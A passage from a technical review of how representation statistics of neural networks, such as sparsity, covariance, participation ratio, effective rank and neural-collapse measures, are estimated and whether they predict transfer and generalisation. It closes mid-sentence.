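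### Number of inputs and features

Using fewer inputs makes the mean distance and the mean angle noisier, but it does not shift them in one direction, provided the average leaves out self-pairs. Off-diagonal covariance does shift, because it averages absolute values. Suppose all features are independent with variance 1, so that the true value is zero. With $M$ inputs, each estimated covariance misses zero by a random amount, and the average size of the miss is about

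$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(M-1)}}.$$

Sampling noise alone can produce a covariance of 0.008 with 10,000 inputs but 0.11 with 50, the number of validation images per ImageNet class. A within-class covariance of 0.11 could therefore be entirely noise, and comparing it with a pooled covariance computed from all the images would be a mistake.

Statistics based on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix have a similar problem. After centring, 50 feature vectors span at most 49 directions, even in a network with 2,048 features. The participation ratio, which estimates how many directions carry the variance, therefore comes out too low when there are few inputs. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate rule:

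$$\frac{1}{\text{measured value}}\approx\frac{1}{M}+\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{\text{true value}}.$$

The true value here is what unlimited inputs and features would give. The rule assumes that all three quantities are large and that the centred vectors have similar lengths. The $1/N$ term matters in neuroscience, where researchers record only some of the neurons in a brain region. In an artificial network all the features are available, so usually only the $1/M$ term needs correcting.

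The effect is large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose network A has a true within-class participation ratio of 40 and network B has 100. The rule without $1/N$ gives 22 for A and 33 for B with 50 images per class, and 39 and 93 with 1,300 images per class, about the size of an ImageNet training class. If both networks are measured with the same number of images, B correctly ranks higher, although the gap is smaller than the true one. But if one group measures A on training images (1,300 per class) and another measures B on validation images (50 per class), A appears higher, at 39 against 33.

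The bias arises because the calculation includes products of an input with itself. The denominator of the participation ratio averages squared inner products over all pairs of inputs, and self-pairs have much larger products than other pairs. With $M$ inputs, self-pairs make up $1/M$ of all pairs, so they inflate the denominator most when $M$ is small. Chun and colleagues correct this by averaging only over combinations of different inputs in both the numerator and the denominator. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. The correction needs at least four inputs, and the computation it requires grows at the same rate as for the usual formula.

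In simulated data with a true value of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. Chun and colleagues also tried it on Llama 3, a language model with 4,096 features per layer, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual formula gave values that were much too low, but the pattern from layer to layer was still roughly right. Correcting only for the number of features made almost no difference, as expected.

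Distances between feature vectors depend on the number of features, $N$, which affects comparisons between networks of different widths. If every feature has the same variance, dividing distances by $\sqrt N$ removes this effect. Dividing by the root-mean-square length of the vectors also removes differences in scale, but it makes the result depend on the mean feature vector, as angles do.

### Which inputs and which layer

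A network fits its training images better than new ones, so feature statistics can differ between the two sets. The ResNet-50s that Kornblith and colleagues trained with the standard loss classify 93.6% of the training images correctly and 77.0% of the validation images. Misclassified images usually lie nearer to other classes, so within-class distances are probably larger on validation images. Kornblith and colleagues measured sparsity on the validation set but class separation on the training set, so the two are hard to compare directly.

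Chou and colleagues give the training set as the default in their appendix, but say in the main text that the main figures use test or validation features. They report both versions, and their geometric measures (such as effective dimension) correlate about equally strongly with transfer on either set. The values of those measures may still differ between the two sets.

The choice of layer can matter even more. After removing the top feature in BERT, the new cosines explain 99.9% of the variance in the old ones in the input layer, but under 5% in the eleventh layer. Jin and colleagues found that sparsity in language models was most clearly related to task difficulty in the final layer, with a weaker and less consistent relation in earlier layers.

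An earlier layer can also work better than the penultimate one. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze publicly available image networks and trained a linear classifier on each layer. They then compared the best earlier layer with the penultimate one on shifted data. The table shows the gain in percentage points when they trained the classifiers on plenty of labelled shifted examples.

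| Dataset | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CMNIST (digits whose colour misleads) | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10C (corrupted images, 10 classes) | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100C (corrupted images, 100 classes) | +1.6 | −0.2 |

Earlier layers also helped classifiers trained only on source data, by 7 points on CMNIST and 20 on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The results were similar with non-linear classifiers and with the number of features held constant, so the width of the earlier layers does not explain the advantage.

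These experiments kept the same classes, so they do not measure transfer to new classes, although Uselis and Oh cite two 2024 studies that reached similar conclusions for new classes. They also used labelled examples of the shifted data to pick the best layer, which someone without target data can't do. Still, for the ResNets at least, poor accuracy from the penultimate layer does not mean that the whole network lacks useful features. Penultimate-layer statistics may therefore be poor predictors of how well a network will do if its user takes features from an earlier layer.

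### A protocol for reporting

Anyone who reports these statistics can avoid most of these problems with six steps:

1. Name the exact layer, its number of features and its activation function, and say whether the values come from before or after pooling and normalisation.
2. State whether the inputs are training or held-out data, and how many there are in total and per class. Use the same inputs for every network, with random cropping and flipping switched off.
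3. Report sparsity as the share of entries with $|z|\le\varepsilon$ and give $\varepsilon$. Add the share before pooling, the Hoyer measure and top-10% energy.
4. Compute distances and angles on the raw vectors first. Give the largest feature's share of the total variance, and repeat the calculation without that feature. If the networks differ in width, divide the distances by $\sqrt N$.
5. For off-diagonal covariance, add a baseline: shuffle each feature's values among the inputs, which keeps the variances but destroys any real covariance, and compute the statistic again. For the participation ratio, use the corrected estimate.
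6. Check whether the ranking of the networks changes under any of these alternatives, and report it if it does.

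## What do pooled statistics miss, and what do spectral and class-aware measures add?

The simple statistics have two limits that better measurement does not remove. Pooling all inputs discards information about their classes. Sparsity and off-diagonal covariance also depend on the choice of axes, even though that choice need not affect a linear classifier. Researchers have therefore added spectral measures, which do not depend on the axes, and class-aware measures, which use the labels.

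### Same statistics, different labels

Suppose the feature vectors of four inputs lie at the corners of a square: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their sparsity and off-diagonal covariance are 0, their mean pairwise distance is 2.28 and their mean pairwise angle is 120 degrees. If the two left corners form one class and the two right corners the other, a vertical line separates the classes perfectly. If each class consists of two opposite corners, no straight line classifies more than three of the four points correctly. The statistics are the same in both cases because their formulas don't use the labels.

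The problem is not confined to toy examples. Whitening is a linear transformation that gives the features zero mean, unit variance and no correlation, so all whitened networks of the same width have the same covariance matrix. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) considers two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, and proves that the linear probe with the smallest squared error on whitened features has the weights

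$$w^*=\tfrac12\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two class means. The mean squared error that remains is $1-\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/4$. The square is already white (if one divides by $M$ in the variance), so the formula applies to it. For left against right, the class means are 2 apart and the error is 0. For the diagonals, both means are at the centre and the error is 1, the same as with no features at all.

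Source labels only partly solve the problem. With them we can measure how well the network separates the old classes, but two target tasks can label the same new images differently, and a marker computed from source data has the same value for both. Such a marker therefore cannot guarantee good performance on a target task. It could still correlate with performance, because real target classes are not arbitrary groupings, and a network may tend to arrange new classes much as it arranges old ones.

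### Dependence on the axes

A linear classifier can undo any rotation, including the one to the principal components, the perpendicular axes along which every off-diagonal covariance is zero. Most real probes penalise large weights, but the usual L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, makes no difference. If a rotation $R$ turns each feature vector $x$ into $Rx$, the weights $WR^{\top}$ give the old scores, because

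$$(WR^{\top})(Rx)=Wx,\qquad \lVert WR^{\top}\rVert^2=\lVert W\rVert^2.$$

So every classifier on the old features has a counterpart on the rotated ones with the same scores and the same L2 penalty. (A penalty on the sum of absolute weights could change.) The best classifier therefore has the same predictions and accuracy before and after rotation, which means that off-diagonal covariance by itself can't make an L2-regularised probe better or worse.

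Training may still tie the axes to something that matters. Kornblith and colleagues compared nine losses and found that the choice of loss changed both the sparsity and the internal representations of the last layers. They compared the representations with centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure unaffected by rotation, so the losses must have altered the arrangement of the feature vectors and not only their orientation.

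Sparsity could therefore be a useful marker of generalisation among such networks, even though rotating the features would destroy the sparsity. But the link may not hold across networks with different activation functions.

### Spectral measures

Spectral measures summarise either the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal components, or the singular values of the feature matrix. Rotating the features or multiplying them all by a constant does not change the three measures below.

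The participation ratio of the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$ is

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}.$$

The participation ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and $N$ if it is spread equally over all $N$ directions. For the toy vectors (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 1.51, 1.33 and 0.07, so the participation ratio is 2.09.

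Effective rank starts from the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the feature matrix and divides each by their sum to get shares $p_k$:

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_l\sigma_l}.$$

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) proposed effective rank as a way to judge networks trained without labels. The toy matrix has singular values of 3.46, 2 and 1, and its effective rank is 2.68. Subtracting the mean first would give 2.59.

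Numerical rank counts the directions whose variance is not negligible. Chou and colleagues count the eigenvalues that are at least a thousandth of the largest one, which gives 3 for the toy vectors. A threshold of a twentieth would give 2.

These measures can disagree widely. The last column of the table gives their values for centred features with 100 directions, one with a variance of 100 and the other 99 with a variance of 1 each.

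| Measure | Toy vectors | One dominant direction out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2.09 | 3.9 |
| Effective rank | 2.68 | 88 |
| Numerical rank | 3 | 100 |

The participation ratio squares the variances, so the largest dominates. The effective rank uses singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so weak directions count for much more. A paper could therefore correctly call this network low-dimensional using the participation ratio or high-dimensional using the effective rank.

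Garrido and colleagues use Cover's theorem to argue for high rank. The theorem says that a random labelling of a set of points is more likely to be linearly separable in more dimensions. For example, four points can be labelled with two classes in 16 ways. In a plane, a straight line can produce at most 14 of these labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two it can't produce are those that give diagonally opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. If the four points span three dimensions, a flat boundary can produce all 16. The argument concerns how well a classifier can fit its training examples, and they describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. They also advise against using rank to compare different training methods.

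Spectral measures computed on pooled features still don't use the labels. The square has a participation ratio of 2 however its corners are labelled. Chou and colleagues compute participation ratio and numerical rank inside each class and average them, but these averages don't capture where the classes lie relative to one another.

### Measures that use the labels

The simplest class-aware measure is within-class distance, the mean distance between two inputs of the same class. On the square it is 2 for left against right and 2.83 for the diagonals. Like all distances it grows with the scale of the features, so it is more informative as a ratio. Kornblith and colleagues use cosine distance, one minus the cosine, and define class separation as

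$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}.$$

The numerator averages over pairs from the same class, and the denominator averages over all pairs. Both include each vector's pair with itself. Class separation is 0.5 for left against right and 0 for the diagonals. It approaches 1 as vectors in the same class come to point in the same direction.

The NC1 score measures neural collapse, the late-training state in which the feature vectors of each class shrink towards a single point. It compares the covariance of vectors around their class means, $\Sigma_W$, with the covariance of the class means themselves, $\Sigma_B$:

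$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac1P\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big).$$

Here $P$ is the number of classes, and $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts $\Sigma_B$ in the directions where the class means differ and ignores all other directions. A low score indicates strong collapse. But for left against right on the square NC1 is exactly 0, although the two vectors of each class are 2 apart. The class means differ only horizontally and the classes spread only vertically, so the formula ignores the spread. (For the diagonals the class means coincide, and the score is undefined.)

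Ignoring that spread is reasonable if the aim is to separate these two classes. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, distinguish two ratios for a pair of classes $i$ and $j$ whose means are a distance $d$ apart:

$$V=\frac{v_i+v_j}{d^2},\qquad \tilde V=\frac{s_i^2}{d^2}.$$

The first uses $v_i$ and $v_j$, the total variance of each class in all directions. The second uses $s_i^2$, the variance of class $i$ along the line between the two means. For left against right, $V$ is 0.5 and $\tilde V$ is 0.

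A short calculation shows why the second ratio matters more. Suppose a classifier knows both class means and assigns each input to the nearer one. It misclassifies an input from class $i$ only if the input strays at least $d/2$ from its mean towards the other class. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity with a given variance can stray that far in one direction, gives

$$\text{error}\le\frac{s_i^2}{s_i^2+d^2/4}=\frac{4\tilde V}{1+4\tilde V}.$$

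If $\tilde V$ is 0.01, the error is at most 3.8%, however large the variance in other directions. Total variance also matters when a classifier has few labelled examples, because spread in any direction makes its estimates of the means less accurate. This effect shrinks as the number of examples grows.

### The GLUE measures

Chou and colleagues rely mainly on a framework called GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency). It treats each class as a solid region, the smallest convex shape that contains all its feature vectors. It then asks how many dimensions are needed to keep the regions apart:

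1. Project the feature vectors onto a randomly chosen subspace with $N'$ dimensions.
2. Check whether a flat boundary through the origin can still separate the classes.
3. Repeat with many random subspaces, and find the smallest $N'$ at which separation succeeds at least half the time.

This is the critical number of neurons, $N_{\text{crit}}$. A low value means that the classes are so well separated that they remain separable after the network loses most of its dimensions. GLUE also has a formula that avoids trying out subspaces:

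$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,\big(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}\big)}.$$

The three quantities on the right describe anchor points, which are the points of each region that determine where the boundary goes, much like the support vectors of a support vector machine. The anchor points change with the random direction that GLUE draws, so each class has a distribution of them.

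- The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ measures how many directions the anchor points of a class vary in.
- The effective radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ measures how far they vary, relative to the position of their centre.
- The effective utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ lies between 0 and 1. It is low when a network has compressed its classes without making them correspondingly easier to separate, and it approaches 0 when each class shrinks to a point.

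For example, two classes with a dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9 need about 11 neurons. Halving the dimension halves this number. The formula holds exactly because GLUE defines the three quantities so that everything except $N_{\text{crit}}$ cancels when their definitions are multiplied out. The formula therefore explains why $N_{\text{crit}}$ is high or low for the classes in the calculation, but doesn't predict anything about other classes.

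The numbers also depend on practical choices. Chou and colleagues draw 50 feature vectors per class, analyse two classes at a time, and first transform the vectors so that the classes are separable. In the ImageNet networks they tabulate, the effective dimension is between about 6 and 13, far below the number of features.

### Why compression can help and hurt

By the formula for $N_{\text{crit}}$, a lower dimension makes the trained classes easier to separate. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, express the same idea as a capacity, the number of classes per neuron that a flat boundary can sort into two random groups:

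$$\alpha_c=\frac{1+R^{-2}}{D}.$$

A layer of 2,048 neurons can handle about 205 classes when the radius is 1 and the dimension is 20, and about 410 if the dimension drops to 10.

Yet Chou and colleagues expect networks with a higher effective dimension to transfer better, and the square shows how both can be true. A network trained only to tell left from right could merge the two right corners into one point and the two left corners into another. Its accuracy would stay perfect and its within-class distance would fall to 0. But a new task of telling top from bottom would become impossible, because it depends entirely on the vertical spread that the merging removed.

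Kornblith and colleagues describe features with high class separation as overfit to the training classes rather than to the training images. Layers of a single network can also differ in this way. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports one test in which a late layer with an NC1 of 0.09 had an average transfer error of 84%, while an earlier layer with an NC1 of 3.8 had an error of 57%.

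High dimension can also help directly when there are only a few labelled examples of each new class. Li and colleagues analyse a classifier that averages $m$ examples of each class and assigns a new input to the nearer average. If two classes have equal spread and the line between their means does not overlap with the directions in which they vary, the error depends on the ratio

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\tfrac12\,\delta^2\sqrt{mD},$$

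where $\delta$ is the distance between the means divided by the radius of the class, and $D$ is the participation ratio of the class. The error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds this ratio. With five examples and $\delta^2=0.2$, it is 24% for a dimension of 10 and 8% for a dimension of 40. In more dimensions, the random error in the average is more nearly perpendicular to the random deviation of the new input, so the two seldom combine to cause a mistake.

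This calculation holds the distance between the means and the total spread fixed while the dimension changes, which rarely happens in training. Still, *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) found that rising dimension accounted for most of the improvement in few-shot accuracy across most layers of deep networks. In the human visual cortex, the distance between the means accounted for it.

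However, high dimension does not guarantee good generalisation. Chou and colleagues note that untrained networks have very high-dimensional classes but generalise poorly. They expect dimension to be informative only among networks that have learned the source classes about equally well.

### How many directions to keep

*Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) works out when compression helps in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model's inputs have $p$ dimensions and vary more strongly in one direction than in any other. The model first finds the principal components of a set of unlabelled inputs and keeps the top $m$. It then fits a linear regression to $n$ labelled examples, using only those $m$ directions.

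Dropping directions loses part of the signal, but keeping them means estimating more weights from the same examples. As long as $m$ is below $n$, noise in the labels contributes an error proportional to

$$\frac{m}{n-m}.$$

With 200 labelled examples, this factor is 0.11 for 20 directions and 9 for 180. It grows without limit as $m$ approaches $n$, then falls again beyond that point. When the target depends on the dominant direction, the best choice of $m$ falls into three regimes:

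| Unlabelled data | Labelled data | Best representation |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Scarce | Keep nearly all directions, since the first stage cannot identify the useful one |
| Plentiful | Scarce | Compress strongly |
| Any amount | Plentiful | Keep nearly all directions |

Njaradi and colleagues also derive the boundary of the last regime. With unlimited unlabelled data, their condition for keeping every direction simplifies to

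$$n>p\left(1+\frac{1}{S(1-r^2)}\right).$$

Here $S$ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, and $r$ is the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the dominant direction. For 2,048 features, $S=1$ and $r^2=0.5$, the boundary is at 6,144 labelled examples. Raising $S$ to 4 lowers the boundary to 3,072. With $S$ still at 1 but the target better aligned with the dominant direction, at $r^2=0.9$, the boundary rises to 22,528.

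Njaradi and colleagues found partial support for the theory in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They trained probes to classify the sentiment of sentences. With 2,000 labelled examples, later checkpoints benefited from stronger compression, but with much larger sets compression did not help. With only about 100 examples, the best number of directions to keep was high again, which they attribute to weak alignment between the task and the dominant directions. Replacing some labels with wrong ones favoured stronger compression, as the theory predicts.

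This appears to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that high dimension helps when examples are few, but the two theories define dimension differently. Li and colleagues count the directions in which a class varies, and their classifier only has to average examples. Njaradi and colleagues count the directions available to a regression, which must estimate a weight for each one.

Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, study a family of tasks that all depend on the same few hidden variables, such as the shape and position of an object. They prove that, under certain conditions, four quantities determine the average error of a simple linear classifier:

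- how strongly the features respond to the hidden variables,
- whether different variables use perpendicular directions of equal variance,
- how much noise lies along those directions,
- the participation ratio.

As the number of labelled examples grows, the errors from weak responses and low dimension vanish, but the errors from overlapping variables and badly placed noise remain. The best features compress the less informative variables when there are few examples and expand those variables when there are many. The best participation ratio therefore rises with the amount of labelled data, as in the move from the second to the third regime of Njaradi and colleagues.

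A marker computed from source data can't account for this, because it doesn't include the number of target examples. Of two candidate networks, the more compressed one may be better for a user with 500 labelled images and worse for a user with 50,000. These theories use linear models and idealised data, so they are more reliable about the direction of such effects than about their size.

### Alignment with the target

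The value of $r$ in the theory of Njaradi and colleagues measures whether the target depends on the directions in which the features vary most. Imani, Hu and White (2021), in *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks*, define a similar quantity for any feature matrix and any list of labels $y$, with each label +1 or −1:

$$\text{alignment}(\tau)=\sum_{k:\,\sigma_k\ge\tau}(u_k\cdot y)^2.$$

The $u_k$ are the left singular vectors of the feature matrix. Each has one entry per input, proportional to that input's component along one direction in feature space. Alignment is high if the labels resemble the $u_k$ with large singular values. Imani and colleagues first scale the feature vectors to a length of at most 1, so that a network cannot score higher just because its activations are larger.

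Two classification tasks on the same feature vectors share every pooled statistic and spectral measure, but their alignment can differ. For example, if the square is stretched into a rectangle with corners at (±3, ±1), a straight line can separate the left corners from the right ones, and another can separate the top from the bottom. After scaling, the singular values are 1.90 for the horizontal direction and 0.63 for the vertical one. At a threshold of 1, the alignment is 4 for left against right and 0 for top against bottom.

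The difference affects a probe that trains for a limited time. Gradient descent on the squared error multiplies the remaining error along direction $k$ by $1-\eta\sigma_k^2$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta=0.25$, the factor is 0.1 for telling left from right and 0.9 for telling top from bottom. After ten steps, the first error is almost gone, while 35% of the second remains. Fitting the weak direction equally well also takes larger weights, which an L2 penalty discourages.

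How training changes alignment depends on the target. Imani and colleagues trained small networks on artificial tasks that combined three of six input variables. Training increased alignment with a related task, which used the same three variables in different roles. Alignment with an unrelated task, which used the other three, fell below that of the raw inputs. When they fitted linear models to 100 labelled examples, the trained features worked better than the raw inputs on the related task and worse on the unrelated one.

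The same pattern appeared in real networks where the tasks were related. Training on ImageNet increased alignment with pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reached a compatible conclusion by testing linear probes that could use only random subsets of the features. Across six image datasets, the probes' reliability was more consistently related to alignment with the task than to a measure of how stable the features' geometry was.

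Alignment requires labelled target examples, so it isn't a marker in the sense of Chou and colleagues. Someone with enough examples to estimate alignment well can usually train a linear probe on them and measure its accuracy directly.

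## Do the statistics predict accuracy on the classes a network was trained on?

Some internal measurements predict test accuracy well. But few of the experiments used the four simple statistics, and fewer used the penultimate layer. Sparsity has received the most attention, and researchers disagree on whether more of it is good or bad.

### Networks that memorise

A large network can fit images with randomly shuffled labels, but only by memorising them, so its accuracy on new images stays near chance. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared such networks with normally trained ones. They used a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. When they set units to zero one after another in random order, training accuracy fell faster in the networks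 that had memorised shuffled labels.

The same measurement also predicted test accuracy when networks were trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 training settings, and computed the area under each network's curve of accuracy against units removed. This area had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When they used it to choose among 48 randomly drawn settings, they picked the best setting only 13% of the time, but one of the best five 83% of the time. On average, the chosen setting's test accuracy was about one point below that of the best setting.

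Chou and colleagues cite "Morcos et al., 2018" for the claim that sparsity, covariance and correlations between features predict test accuracy. If they mean this paper, it doesn't support the claim, because it measures none of the three.

Class selectivity is the closest it comes to measuring sparsity. A unit's selectivity is its average activation on the class that activates it most minus its average on all other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A selectivity of 1 means the unit responds to only one class, so with ten equally common classes it is inactive on at least 90% of inputs. But a unit that is active on a random tenth of the images is just as sparse and has a selectivity near 0.

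Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature across a batch of inputs, lowered selectivity in the CIFAR-10 networks and made them more robust to removing units. Selective units were also no more important than others. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 for the digits network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where the negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. These results weakly suggest that very selective, and therefore sparse, features are not an advantage.

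The sign for covariance is harder to guess. A network can still work after losing a unit if other units carry the same information, and this redundancy raises covariance. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a different reason to favour correlated features. It derives an upper limit on the generalisation gap of fully connected networks. Each layer contributes its size multiplied by the number of directions its features effectively use, so correlated features, which use fewer directions, lower the limit. A network with uncorrelated features could still have a small gap, because the true gap can be far below the limit.

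### Sparsity shortly before overfitting

Overfitting often shows up during training as a test loss that starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling. Huesmann, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured activation sparsity before and after this point. They trained a basic network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers three times on CIFAR-100. The test loss began to rise after the fourth pass over the data. Sparsity rose at almost the same time, and in the second convolutional layer it jumped slightly earlier. With batch normalisation, the test loss did not noticeably rise, and sparsity levelled off below its maximum. They report the same tendency in VGG16, ResNet-50 and Xception.

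In another run, half the test set was replaced with training images. The test loss then no longer showed the overfitting, but sparsity still rose. Such a signal would be useful to someone who suspects that test images have leaked into the training set.

Their sparsity is not a count of zeros, however. At each position in the image, a layer's $D$ filters produce $D$ numbers. Huesmann and colleagues take these before the ReLU, turn them into shares $p_l$ with the softmax function, and compute

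$$s=1-\frac{1}{D}\exp\Big(-\sum_{l=1}^{D}p_l\ln p_l\Big).$$

The result is 0 if all filters respond equally and $1-1/D$ if one filter dominates completely. With four filters, $s$ is 0.37 for outputs of (2, 0, 0, 0) and 0.75 for (20, 0, 0, 0). The share of zeros after the ReLU is 0.75 in both cases, so $s$ can rise simply because the activations grow.

Growing activations could also explain the test loss. A network that already fits its training images can lower its training loss further by enlarging its scores, but this makes its mistakes on test images more expensive. With two classes, a wrong answer that leads by 1 costs 1.3 and one that leads by 10 costs 10, although accuracy is the same. Both curves could therefore rise together without any link between silent features and accuracy. The result for batch normalisation fits this explanation too, because batch normalisation limits the growth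 of activations. Recording their size alongside $s$ would show how much of the rise it accounts for. (Huesmann and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on $s$, which is a more direct test of cause and effect.)

### The 2020 competition

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, set up a contest in predicting generalisation, and Martin and Mahoney later analysed its public networks. The full collection has 550 image networks in eight tasks, and the networks in each task were trained on the same dataset with different settings. All had at least 99% training accuracy, so predicting the generalisation gap was nearly equivalent to predicting test accuracy. Entrants could develop their measures on four tasks and were judged on the other four.

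The score works as follows:

1. Choose two training settings, such as learning rate and batch size, and group the networks that share both values.
2. For each pair of networks in a group, record which has the higher measure and which has the larger gap.
3. Compute how much the first answer reveals about the second (their mutual information), as a percentage of the maximum.
4. Repeat for every choice of two settings and keep the lowest result.

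A measure that orders 75% of the pairs correctly in every group scores about 19, and so does one that orders 25% correctly, because mutual information does not depend on the sign of the correlation.

Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry. One part of it is the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the scatter inside classes with the distance between class centres:

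$$\frac{S_i+S_j}{M_{ij}}.$$

Here $S_i$ is the typical distance of class $i$'s feature vectors from their centre, and $M_{ij}$ is the distance between the centres of classes $i$ and $j$. The expression above is averaged over pairs of classes and multiplied by a measure of how well the network classifies blends of two training images from the same class.

Their two other entries used margins. A margin is the distance from an input, or from its representation in a hidden layer, to the nearest decision boundary. The table combines scores from *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) with those of a later measure from *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023).

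| Measure | Development tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering × accuracy on blends (winner) | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| Margin on blended images | 31.6 | 13.9 |
| Margin on altered images | 30.1 | 9.3 |
| Constrained input margin (2023) | 29.3 | 27.0 |

The margin entries led on the development tasks but lost more than half their score on the held-out ones. Much of the winner's lead came from one held-out task, with networks trained on pictures of flowers, where it scored 44.0 and the margin measured on blended images scored 11.5. Over the other three held-out tasks, the winner averaged 15.9 and the same margin measure averaged 14.7.

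In 2023, Mouton and colleagues improved on ordinary input margins by measuring the distance to the decision boundary only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most. This raised the average rank correlation with test accuracy from 0.24 to 0.66. On one task, though, the relationship between margin and accuracy differed between networks with two convolutional layers and networks with six, so comparisons were less reliable across depths than among networks of the same depth.

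None of these entries is one of the four simple statistics, and the winner did not rely on the penultimate layer. Natekar and Sharma computed the generic version of their index on the first layer, where it scored only 1.8 on CIFAR-10 without the blends, compared with 25.2 on the third layer from the end. They suggest that the penultimate layer may be uninformative here because all networks that fit their training data have tight clusters there, whether or not they generalise. They also conclude that compact clusters help generalisation, but the contest's score can't confirm this because it would be the same if compact clusters hurt generalisation.

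### Which networks are sparsest?

Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, compared untrained networks with networks trained on correct and on random labels. For every connection into a layer, they multiply the weight by the incoming activation, and they count the connection as significant if this product is large enough. A layer is sparse if few connections are significant. The order of the three networks depended on the layer:

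| Network and layer | Sparsest | Denser |
|---|---|---|
| Small AlexNet on CIFAR-10, second-to-last layer | Random labels | Correct labels, then untrained |
| Small AlexNet on CIFAR-10, last layer | Untrained | Both trained networks |
| InceptionV3 on ImageNet, last layer | Correct labels | Untrained, then random labels |

They infer a "goldilocks zone" from the first row, with too few significant connections indicating memorisation and too many indicating that the network has learned little. But the random-label network is the densest in the third row, so the zone does not hold even in their own results.

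It is also doubtful that the count reflects sparse features. As printed, the threshold is the number of inputs multiplied by the sum of the products. If a neuron receives the products 0, 0, −1 and 0.5, the threshold is 4 × (−0.5) = −2, and all four connections count as significant, including the two from silent features. If the products are 0, 0, 1 and 0.5, the threshold is 6 and none of them counts. Unless the code differs from the formula, the statistic mostly reflects whether a neuron's total input is negative. The analysis also used the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. For random labels this accuracy stays near chance, so the chosen network may not have finished memorising.

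One of their side experiments measured the average distance between activation vectors from different classes. In InceptionV3 this distance was 13.6 before training, 15.7 after training on correct labels and 29.6 after training on random labels. Training on correct labels lowered it from 21.1 to 13.7 in a ResNet-50 and from 30.9 to 24.3 in a vision transformer. A large distance therefore does not show that a network has learned to separate classes. In InceptionV3 the average distance within a class was about 99% of the distance between classes for both kinds of labels, so the ratio could not be used to identify the network that had memorised random labels either.

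Li, You and colleagues (2022) provide a cleaner test in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, because they simply count non-zero activations. They studied transformers, whose layers contain small networks that expand each vector, apply a ReLU and shrink it again. Before training, about half the expanded entries are non-zero, since random weights produce positive and negative numbers equally often. In a trained vision transformer, only 6.3% were.

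They then replaced some of the labels with random ones. The activations became sparser as the share of random labels rose to 70%. At 100%, the first five layers became sparser still and the remaining seven became denser, but every layer still had fewer than 10% non-zero activations. Networks that memorise random labels are therefore far closer in sparsity to normally trained networks than to untrained ones. This sparsity seems to come from training itself, whether or not the network learns anything that generalises.

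### Sparsity and flat minima

A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely increase the loss. Many researchers associate flat minima with good generalisation. Silent neurons might be associated with flatness because, when a ReLU neuron's input is well below zero, a small change to its incoming weights leaves its output at zero, and its outgoing weights have no effect.

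Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, turn this link into an equation for the expanded layers of transformers and similar networks. In outline,

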